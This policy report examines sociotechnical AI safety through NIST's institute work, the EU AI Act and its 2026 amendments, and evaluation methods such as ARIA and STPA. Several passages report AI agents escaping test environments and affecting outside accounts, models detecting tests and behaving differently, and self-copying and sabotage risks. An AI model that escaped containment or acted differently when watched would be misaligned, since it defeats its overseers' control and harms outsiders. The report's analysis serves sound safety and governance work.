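Serena Oduro, a policy manager at Data & Society, recounts in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) that she attended the workshop and asked for all the groups, not only the one on society and technology, to address the concerns of civil society. She argued that bias affects evaluation, red teaming and synthetic content. NIST did not take up the suggestion, and the Society and Technology group became the Safety and Security group. Oduro calls this "an early harbinger" of later conflict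 between AI safety work and attention to harms that affect the public.

NIST's records support the outline of Oduro's account. By 2024, NIST described the consortium's five areas of work as generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. None of the five mentions society. Neither the records nor Oduro gives a reason for the change.

It is also unclear how much work disappeared with the name. On the slides, the proposed group had two topics, standards and putting the AI Risk Management Framework into practice. Neither is specifically about discrimination, and Kelly said in July 2024 that a consortium task force was working on adoption of the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, a page last updated in March 2025, still listed the task about society and technology. But no group was named for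 that task any longer, which made it easier to neglect.

Oduro asked for a separate group on society and for the other groups to cover the subject too. Either arrangement alone can cause problems at any institute. If only a separate group covers society, the other groups can treat it as someone else's subject, much as NIST's first draft framework treated accuracy as purely technical. If all the groups share the subject, nobody may be responsible for it. Doing both would have avoided these problems, but it would have required more people and meetings.

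### How the institutes compare

By November 2024, the AI Safety Institute counted ten such bodies in an international network. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened that month, describes its goal as advancing "the science of AI safety" so that governments can understand and act on the risks of advanced AI. The risks it names are impersonation, fraud, and AI systems that are dangerous or "hinder human oversight".

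| Institute and document | Is the word used? | Is the idea present? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, founding paper, November 2023 | Yes, five times, with a definition | Yes, especially in the plans for societal impacts |
| US, consortium notice, November 2023 | Once, in a list of skills | In part, through one task and the risk framework |
| US, strategic vision, May 2024 | No | Yes, from model capabilities to effects on society |
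| Canada, statement of its goal | No | In part, through risks from deployment and weaker oversight |

Japan's government also described its planned institute in early 2024. A passage that NAIAC quotes lists research on "AI safety evaluation methods" as one of the institute's roles. The phrase could mean testing models alone or studying them in use, so it does not show which approach Japan intended.

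Canada came closer to the idea in its research program. When the country's safety institute launched, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports its work, said the institute would address "societal, technical and ethical challenges" (CIFAR, 2024). CIFAR used the word itself in March 2026, when it announced more than $1 million for work on "sociotechnical challenges in AI safety".

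## The idea in the EU AI Act, from 2019 guidelines to the 2026 amendments

The European Union has put parts of the sociotechnical idea into binding law, which the UK and US institutes had no power to do. In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, appointed a group of independent experts on AI, who began by writing voluntary guidelines. The group received more than 500 comments on a first draft and presented the final version on April 8, 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and define robustness "from a technical perspective while taking into account its social environment".

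### From the guidelines to Recital 27

In their introduction, the experts wrote that trust in AI depends on the whole "socio-technical" system around it as well as on the technology's own properties, as it does in aviation or nuclear power. Efforts to make AI trustworthy therefore had to cover everyone and every process involved throughout the system's life. This is a fairly strong form of the methodological claim, but companies did not have to act on it.

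Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that governments had mostly responded to the risks of AI with guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on August 1, 2024. The word "sociotechnical" does not appear, with or without a hyphen, in the first 130 of the Act's 180 recitals or in the articles discussed below. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, guide courts in interpreting the articles but create no duties themselves.

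Recital 27 summarizes the experts' seven non-binding principles, which include human oversight, technical robustness, fairness and societal well-being. It encourages companies and standards bodies to use them in voluntary codes. Its summary of robustness covers faults and attacks but omits the social environment. Any sociotechnical requirements would be in the Act's articles.

### One hiring system under the rules

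The Act assigns duties mainly to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses one in its own work. If a software company sells a supermarket chain and a city council a tool that ranks job applications, the company is the provider, and the chain and the council are deployers.

The European Union classifies hiring tools as high-risk because they can affect people's livelihoods and repeat old patterns of discrimination. A tool that only removes duplicate applications could be exempt from the strict rules, but one that builds a profile of each applicant cannot be. Under the 2026 amendments, the main duties for hiring tools start on December 2, 2027.

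The company must run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use. The process must cover both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the instructions that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, the instructions might tell recruiters to read every application, but a recruiter with one afternoon to review 400 may read only the top 20. The tool has in effect rejected the other 380 people, although the company sold it as an aid to human judgment. Because the company could have predicted this, it has to reduce the risk or at least warn its customers. It must also consider risks that arise from the interaction between the tool and its surroundings, a requirement that expresses the descriptive claim in legal terms.

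Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls "automation bias". The employer must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job.

Awareness may not be enough, as NIST had warned in its guidance on bias. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study relaxed their checking even though they knew how accurate their AI was. The Act has a firmer rule for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, but not for hiring tools. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. If each reviewer independently misses half of the errors, a quarter get through,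 but if both miss the same errors because they trust the machine for the same reason, half get through.

AI literacy is a duty for providers and deployers of all AI systems, including low-risk ones. The original Article 4 required them to ensure "a sufficient level" of it among their staff, as far as they could. For instance, a recruiter would need to know whether a score of 80 means that an applicant will probably do well or only that the applicant resembles people hired in the past.

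Deployers have further duties because, according to Recital 93, "risks can as well stem from how such AI systems are used". The chain and the council must follow the instructions, watch how the tool performs and keep its automatic records for at least six months. They must tell applicants that they are using it, and a rejected applicant can in many cases ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. Employers who use high-risk AI on their own staff must first inform the workers and their representatives.

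Before using the tool, the council must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The council has to describe how and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain banks and insurers. The supermarket chain is none of these, so it does not have to do the assessment, although it may reject far more people with the same tool.

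The Act gives affected people little say even in the council's assessment. Deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate, which is about as weak as NIST's advice on consultation. Officials were again slowest to adopt the idea's normative claim, that affected people should take part in decisions.

After the sale, the company must collect and analyze data on how the tool performs, including data from its customers, and report serious incidents to the authorities. In Leveson's terms, this is the feedback that a controller needs. But no monitoring plan can easily make hiring data complete, because employers learn how the people they hired turned out and almost nothing about the people they rejected. If the tool wrongly ranks good applicants near the bottom, its performance data may still look excellent.

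### A law built like product-safety law

The Act follows the method the EU uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set general requirements, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and standards bodies write the technical details. Once the Commission accepts a standard, authorities presume that a product that meets it also meets the corresponding legal requirements. The provider then attaches the CE mark and can sell the product throughout the EU.

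The company selling the hiring tool will check its own compliance. Among high-risk uses such as hiring, lending and policing, only biometrics may need an outside assessor. The European Union says this arrangement is suitable for at least an initial phase, partly because certifiers have limited experience with high-risk AI systems.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz had already criticized the 2021 proposal for this reliance on standards. Dobbe's later argument that safety is a property of the whole system makes the objection more specific. A standard for the hiring tool can set an error rate and a format for the tool's records, but it is much harder for a standard to settle how many applications a recruiter should read, who at the supermarket chain may switch the tool off, or whether anyone should rank applicants this way.

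Legal scholars also objected to the power the proposal gave to private standards bodies. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that these bodies would make value-laden decisions with little experience of fundamental rights. Smuha and Karen Yeung have argued that a framework made for product safety is poorly suited to such rights. Engineers can agree on how much lead a toy may contain, but deciding whether a hiring process is fair requires balancing the interests of applicants and employers. Large companies can afford to send more people to standards meetings than jobseekers can. The Act encourages balanced representation in these meetings but doesn't guarantee it.

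The Act places some requirements on organizations, so the charge that it leaves them out is only partly right. Providers must have a quality management system that assigns responsibilities to managers and staff, and deployers have the duties described above. But the formal assessment applies to the product. A provider needs a new one if it changes the tool's purpose, or changes its software in a way that may affect compliance. If the supermarket chain cut its recruiting team from ten people to two, the tool would be the same and no new assessment would be required, even though the sociotechnical system would have changed more than it does after most software updates. The chain would still have to assign competent people to oversee the tool, but nobody would routinely check whether two people could do it.

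Supporters of product law can reply that it works on companies that would ignore advice. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can take its product off the market. Inspectors and manufacturers already know the method from other goods. The rules are uniform, so a company does not face 27 national versions, and an applicant in Portugal has the same protection as one in Finland. The voluntary Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights set higher expectations for developers on consultation, but a new administration could take it down.

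A standard can also be sociotechnical. For example, it could require providers of hiring tools to test them with working recruiters, by planting known errors in the rankings and measuring how many the recruiters catch. The Commission can write its own specifications if a standard does not adequately address fundamental rights. The critics' case is therefore stronger against the way standards bodies usually work than against product law itself. Another weakness of the structure is that duties become hard to enforce if the standards arrive late.

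### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", and it must be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

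This definition links a technical cause to a social effect. In practice, most cases depend on the technical side, because the law presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based partly on how many people and businesses use it. In Recital 111, the European Union accepts that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release, or when deployers interact with it.

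The hiring example shows why a risk can be societal rather than specific to any one user. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers, and each employer's tool has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the tools err independently, all five reject her only about three times in 10,000. If all five rely on the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, she has a 20% chance of being rejected by all of them. Each employer would see the same error rate in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference by assessing only its own tool.

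The Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how providers can meet their obligations. Independent experts drafted it with about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft had also listed large-scale discrimination. Signatories still have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and society. But they have more discretion over which of these they pursue, such as the harm to the applicant shut out by five employers.

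The Code is more sociotechnical in its methods than in its list of risks. Besides testing a model, signatories can study incidents, interview experts or consult communities about its effects on people. They can run human uplift studies, like those the UK institute planned, and they have to keep gathering evidence after release. They also commit to assigning responsibility for systemic risk at each level of management, funding that work, and promoting a "healthy risk culture" in which staff can challenge decisions. Kroll and colleagues had included the developer's incentives and culture in their definition of an AI system, and with the Code a regulator has asked companies to manage them.

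Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's obligations.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation 2026/1744, amended the Act with effect from July 27, 2026. It delayed the articles on risk management and human oversight and the list of deployer duties, but did not rewrite them. It also did not rewrite the definition of systemic risk, though it changed several of the provisions around these parts of the Act.

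| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | Duties start August 2, 2026 | Duties start December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties start August 2, 2027 | Duties start August 2, 2028 |
| AI literacy | Ensure a sufficient level, as far as possible | Support its development, with no guaranteed level |
| Rights impact assessment | Adds to any data protection assessment | May reuse parts of that assessment |
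| Monitoring after sale | Binding template for the provider's plan | Guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027 |
| Use of sensitive data to find bias | Open to providers of high-risk systems | Also open to deployers and to providers of other AI |
| Codes of practice | Commission could make a code generally valid | Commission publishes an assessment of whether it is adequate |

The European Union gave late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the main reasons for the delay. Critics of the reliance on standards had worried about who would write them, but their lateness turned out to be the more immediate problem.

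A related rule may matter more than the delay. If a provider has sold even one unit of a tool before the new starting date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. The supermarket chain could buy an old hiring tool in 2029, dismiss most of its recruiters and let the tool make nearly all the decisions, and the high-risk duties would apparently still not apply, although discrimination and data protection law would. For private employers, the duties depend on a change in the tool's design, even though a change in how it is used can do as much harm. Public authorities such as the council, and their suppliers, must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

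The new literacy duty is weaker than the old one, but by less than it first appears, because the old one already required only best efforts. Companies must still consider their staff's experience, the setting, and the people on whom they will use the AI. Because the monitoring template is voluntary, a company that understands hiring may write a better plan than officials could, but a careless company will find it easier to write one with little substance.

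Other changes extend the sociotechnical idea. One lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, because bias can also result from what deployers do. The supermarket chain could use such data to check whether its recruiters overrule the tool more often for one group than another. The chain is not required to check, and it must follow strict safeguards if it does.

The amendments also deal with companies that turn a general tool into a high-risk one. If the chain adapted a chatbot to rank applicants, it would become a provider. The chatbot's maker would have to tell the chain about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give the chain technical access for testing. But the maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The chain may therefore not get information it needs to protect applicants because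 of a sentence in the terms of use.

Supervision is now more centralized. The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can enter a provider's premises in the EU, examine records, question staff and impose daily penalties. If a model developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while a national authority would supervise the supermarket chain using it. If the national authority suspected a fault in the tool, it could ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office would have to say within four months whether it intended to act. Each supervisor could leave a harm that arises from the combination of tool and workplace to the other, much as the US institute and sector regulators could have done with bias in lending and hiring.

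The European Union also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", which helps determine when AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety. This makes sense for a machine's energy-saving feature, but accidents can also happen without any part malfunctioning, as in Leveson's account of the Mars Polar Lander crash.

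### When a laboratory's own tests cause harm

In 2026 the Commission scrutinized OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had left their test environments. The case raises the question of whether the Act, which focuses on products, also covers a laboratory's own conduct.

The Act may not cover such tests because of its research exemption. To protect scientific freedom, it excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The duties for general-purpose models begin once a provider places a model on the EU market. On a plain reading, the Act doesn't cover an agent running on an unreleased model in a California laboratory, even if the agent affects a server elsewhere.

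The exemption is weaker if the company already sells the model in the EU. The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, and Recital 115 extends the duty to report serious incidents to those caused by "the development or use of the model". It would be odd to exempt an attack by the company's own agent when the company would have to report the same attack by a customer's agent. Both companies also signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to guarding against models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage from inside.

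It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that the company releases later. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which suggests that providers must manage risks from that point. But the company could argue that it had no such duty when the incident happened, because it had not yet put the model on the market. The Commission could still ask, at release, whether the company had considered the incident in its risk assessment.

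The gap looks real for a model that a company uses only internally. One argument against this is that the exception for internal use in Recital 97 assumes that "the rights of natural persons are not affected", and an agent that breaks into other people's accounts may well affect them. But that passage deals mainly with models that a provider has already built into products, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. Computer-crime law still applies, but it usually deals with break-ins after they happen and does not require anyone to test the containment beforehand.

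The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A company that deliberately tried its hiring tool on real applicants would therefore need a plan and safeguards. This limit may not help the Commission if an agent reached the internet because its containment failed, since the developer could say it never meant to run a real-world test.

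Product law uses release to the market as a proxy for the moment when outsiders face a risk. This works well for a toy, which cannot hurt a child before it leaves the factory, but poorly for AI agents with network access. A laboratory, its staff and its agents form a sociotechnical system that can harm outsiders before release. Kroll and colleagues' definition of an AI system as "deployed" has a similar limit. Legislators could close the gap without regulating research in general by starting the duties when a developer gives a highly capable model tools or network access that could affect people outside the company.

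## What the idea asks of testing and engineering, 2023 to 2026

A law can require a developer to assess how an AI system will affect people, but someone still has to design the assessment. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed a framework for such assessments in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models governments wanted to test. Their framework drew on Leveson and on the fairness researchers who had described the five traps.

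### One harm at three layers

The framework has three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, such as training data, outputs and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it works for them and how it affects them. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

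Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the layers with misinformation, which includes false medical information. Suppose a person asks a chatbot about a sudden, severe headache, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot wrongly suggests a migraine.

| Layer | What the evaluator needs to find out | Suitable methods | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often the chatbot's medical statements are false | Benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers), doctors' ratings, attempts to provoke false answers | The model's developer |
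| Human interaction | Whether people believe a false statement and stay at home | Experiments with volunteers, observation of patients, records of real conversations | The company that built the medical app, or a health authority |
| Systemic impact | Whether more people reach hospital too late, or stop trusting medical advice | Trials in a few clinics, comparisons of places with and without the chatbot, long-running surveys | Health authorities and independent researchers |

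Counting false statements is not enough, because people may ignore an absurd claim and act on a plausible one. The system under test may also differ from the one people use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output changes when it can search the web, so a test through a programming interface can miss features of the public product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are also increasingly likely to detect some tests and behave differently in them.

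The other layers also have weaknesses. Volunteers in an experiment are not really ill, so they may take less care than patients would. Hospital statistics cover real patients, but they arrive late and reflect many influences besides a chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues therefore recommend work at all three layers, not necessarily in order. For example, a health authority could study an older symptom checker before anyone had trained the new model.

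Two systems that look equal at the capability layer can differ in potential harm because one has more users. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for good support 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated the potential harm to be about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. They based these estimates on surveys and assumed habits of use, and did not observe the harm itself.

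Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for systemic impact to outside bodies such as governments. These bodies can have more relevant expertise, as a health authority understands hospitals better than a software company does. But the authority cannot connect late arrivals to the chatbot unless it knows who used it, and the company holds those records. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such data put application developers in a key position to study systemic impact too. Their division of work therefore depends on companies sharing the data.

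### What the 86% counts

The 86% figure that the US advisory committee NAIAC cited comes from the same research. In a summary, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report that 85.6% of evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

Weidinger and colleagues counted published evaluation methods rather than the tests developers ran, so a benchmark that every company runs weekly counts once, as does a single interview study. They included evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of by October 10, 2023, and that somebody had applied to a generative AI system. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, so there had been little opportunity to study its long-term effects. The 86% figure may therefore overstate how lopsided the field would remain. It may also understate the imbalance in daily practice, because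 developers can rerun a benchmark far more often than an interview study.

Many of the same researchers then searched more systematically. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published in English between January 2018 and December 15, 2023. It again found few studies of human interaction or systemic impact, and suggested that AI practitioners favor automated benchmarks partly because they know them well.

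Later counts also find that fewer measures assess interaction than assess the model or its output, but they do not update DeepMind's 86%. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) examined 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. Of the measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between user and output (some assessed more than one). The share for interaction is higher than in the DeepMind count, but the review also covers older kinds of AI and includes many questionnaires about trust, nearly all of which concern interaction. Its database search ended in August 2023, so its evidence is no newer than DeepMind's.

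Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for predefined risks, 89% used fixed data, and 68% examined single exchanges instead of longer conversations. Most benchmarks are therefore narrow, but the review did not cover other kinds of evaluation, so it cannot be used to judge how rare those are.

### Three levels of testing at NIST

NIST launched its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program in May 2024 (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, *NIST Invites AI Developers to Submit Models for Risk Assessment Testing*, 2024). Reva Schwartz, lead author of NIST's guidance on bias, was first author of ARIA's evaluation plan.

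ARIA tests each application at three levels. In model testing, evaluators give it a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task and then answer a questionnaire. The first two levels mostly concern capability, the last concerns human interaction, and none covers systemic impact.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications for the pilot. NIST chose three harmless tasks to stand in for serious ones. In the first, an application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private information. In the second, it planned meals around people's diets, which stood in for the risks of personalized advice. In the third, it planned trips, and red teamers tried to make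 it confidently state falsehoods, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations. NIST combined their judgments with the testers' answers in a Contextual Robustness Index, which its *ARIA Design Document* describes as a measure of whether an application stays reliable and trustworthy in different settings. The index runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) published example results for three applications.

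| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each had a different task, but comparing the three levels of testing for a single application is informative. The riskiest result came from red teaming for application A, from field testing for B and from model testing for C. An evaluator who had used only fixed prompts would have found little wrong with the trip planner and would have judged the meal planner much more harshly than the field testers did, perhaps because the fixed prompts included odd requests, such as hamburgers that were "the more raw, the better". In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels, so a good result at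 one level does not offset a bad one at another.

The television application also shows that a system can follow its main rule and still serve people badly. Field testers' responses gave it a risk score of zero for spoilers, but 5 out of 10 on each of three other questions because the testers found its answers only moderately helpful, complete and satisfying. NIST also counts withholding permitted information as a violation, so an application cannot get a perfect score by refusing to answer.

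The pilot tested the method more than the safety of the applications. The scores covered only whether the applications were valid and reliable, and the field testers were following instructions rather than planning a real dinner. The conversations were also hard to judge. In 111 of 741 answers about whether an application had broken its rules, annotators said they could not tell. NIST plans to refine how it weights the results and reports uncertainty.

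In the GovCIO Media & Research article *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST official Mark Przybocki said the agency saw value in both general and context-specific testing, a balance it had also sought in its bias guidance. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, which other organizations can adapt to their own tasks.

### A correct diagnosis that did not reach the patient

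The clearest evidence that model scores can fail to predict what happens to users comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical cases and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. Doctors had prepared the ten cases and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

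Given the full description without a human user, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without an assigned model had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for people with or without them.

The transcripts show that some correct answers were lost because the models did not have all the facts. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out important information. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models named a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model.

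The rest of the loss happened after the model had given the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and people had to decide which to believe. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Some errors did come from the models. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

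Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models exam questions on the same medical topics, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the human ones.

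The participants in this study were not ill, and nobody's health depended on their answers. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and a newer one might ask more questions, get the missing facts and perform much better with the same participants. The figures therefore do not show how today's chatbots affect patients, but they do show that an exam score is not enough to determine this. Doctors can have the same problem. Bean and colleagues cite one earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors using a language model made only slightly better diagnoses than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors.

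The same method applies to deliberate misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring which malicious tasks a person and an AI system can accomplish together, as the UK institute had planned to do in its human uplift evaluations. Bean's results suggest that an AI system's score alone could also overstate this danger, because a novice might fail to get or use the system's help. The score could understate the danger from an expert who knows what to ask.

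### Finding hazards before anyone uses the system

Studies like these reveal problems after a system is built. Leveson and Thomas's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is a way to look for them earlier. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes it as a sequence that starts with the outcomes people want to avoid and works back to their causes.

Suppose a regional health service offers a chatbot that advises people whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. It also flags conversations that may be urgent for a nurse, who reads them and phones the person if necessary.

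The analysts first identify losses, which are outcomes that nobody will accept. Here, one loss is a death that prompt treatment would have prevented. They then identify hazards, which are conditions that can lead to a loss, such as a person with an urgent illness not being on the way to urgent care. Following *From Silos to Systems* (2024), they define hazards within a boundary that includes the parts that designers, developers or automated agents have some control over. The health service can influence how soon a patient with bleeding around the brain reaches a hospital, though it cannot prevent the bleeding.

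Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what can direct whom and what information comes back. Managers choose the supplier, approve updates and set the nurse's hours. The supplier changes the model. The chatbot advises patients, and the nurse can overrule it. The patient is also a controller, since only the patient decides whether to go to the hospital. Information comes back through patients' messages, flagged conversations and hospital records.

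The analysts then look for ways each controller's actions could be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because a controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. *From Silos to Systems* describes an unsafe control action in five parts: who acts, the kind of error, the action, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, a chatbot (who) gives (the kind of error) advice to stay at home (the action) to someone with a sudden, severe headache (the context), so an urgent illness goes untreated (the hazard).

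Finally, they write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Causal scenario | Could a test of the model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Advises staying at home in an emergency | The patient does not mention that the headache was sudden, and the chatbot does not ask | Yes, if test messages omit the facts that real people omit |
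| Patient | Stays at home after reading the right diagnosis | The chatbot listed it beside two milder conditions | No |
| Nurse | Phones the patient too late | An update doubles the number of flagged conversations | No |
| Supplier | Installs an update without warning | The contract does not require notice | No |
| Managers | Keep the chatbot running after it starts to miss emergencies | The hospital does not record which patients used it | No |

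In the nurse's case, a better model can make the service worse even if nobody trusts it too much. Suppose ten patients a day have an urgent illness. The old model flags 24 conversations, including eight of the ten urgent ones. The nurse needs 15 minutes to read each conversation, or six hours for all of them, so she reaches all eight patients during her eight-hour shift. The new model finds all ten urgent patients but flags 48 conversations, which would take 12 hours to read. If the nurse takes them in order of arrival, she gets through 32, or two-thirds, and reaches only about seven of the ten urgent patients.

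A capability evaluation would correctly show that the model's detection rate had risen from 80% to 100%. Nothing in the service has malfunctioned, just as no component broke on Mars Polar Lander. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that AI systems could also fail without any component breaking.

Each finding becomes a safety constraint that somebody has to enforce. The health service might decide that no update goes live until the nurse has enough hours to handle the expected number of flags. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a similar rule for much more capable AI. Safeguards must match the deployed model's actual abilities at all times, and if those abilities exceed what the safeguards can handle, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

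Some of the constraints are ordinary engineering tasks. The chatbot could sort flagged conversations by urgency, so that the nurse reached the sickest patients first, and it could always ask whether a headache began suddenly. STPA therefore gives engineers more to build than the five traps did. But it does not estimate how often each scenario will occur, and it covers only the scenarios that analysts think of. The table does not show whether more patients will die because of the nurse's backlog or because they misread a list. To find out, the health service would need an experiment like Bean's or its own records.

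### Who has to act before a safeguard works

These results support the ecosystem view, which judges technical safety work by its effect on everyone involved. On this view, a higher model score counts as progress only if it brings some benefit to the people the system is meant to help or protect.

Bean and colleagues' figures show how this idea can change an engineer's priorities. If the models had named a relevant condition every time when working alone, and the same proportion of successes had been lost once people used them, at most about 36% of people would have named one, up from 34.5%. If instead people had kept every relevant condition that came up in their conversations, at least 66% would have named one. This calculation is rough, since a better model might also explain its answers better. But it suggests that a team with time for one project should improve how the chatbot asks questions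 and presents its answers rather than its medical knowledge.

Under the ecosystem view, changing the model itself is sometimes the better choice. A developer who corrects a fault in a model can help every hospital at once, whereas each hospital has to train its own nurses. The choice depends on where harm arises and who can prevent it most reliably.

It also makes some less prestigious kinds of engineering more valuable, and shows who else has to do something before they protect anyone.

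| Technical work | Who else has to act |
|---|---|
| A report button that saves the conversation and the model's version | Users have to report problems, the deployer has to pass the reports on, and the developer has to investigate |
| Monitoring after release | The deployer has to record what happened to people, and someone needs the authority to suspend the system |
| Secure access for outside evaluators | The developer has to open the real product to tests, and regulators or customers have to use the results |
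| Tools that let a deployer test an update and return to the old version | The deployer's staff need time to run the tests before each update |
| Hidden watermarks in AI-generated images | Websites have to check for them, and readers have to understand the labels |

Watermarks show what can go wrong when people judge a safeguard by its technical performance alone. Engineers can measure how reliably software detects a watermark, but the watermark does nothing until a website checks for it and tells readers. Weidinger and colleagues also point to evidence that labeling some content as fake can make people more likely to believe unlabeled content, so watermarking only some fake images could make the rest more convincing.

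Besides incident reports and monitoring, Weidinger and colleagues call for quick ways to help people who are harmed, and for AI systems flexible enough that developers can turn reports into fixes. Monitoring can also improve earlier tests. Yu and colleagues combined a model's refusal rates on harmful requests with data on how often people make such requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those for hateful content, a little over twice the rate. But people asked for hateful content more often, so the estimated number of unrefused requests in real use was about six times as high for hateful content as for self-harm. A developer would still have to weigh this against severity, because one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than several hateful jokes.

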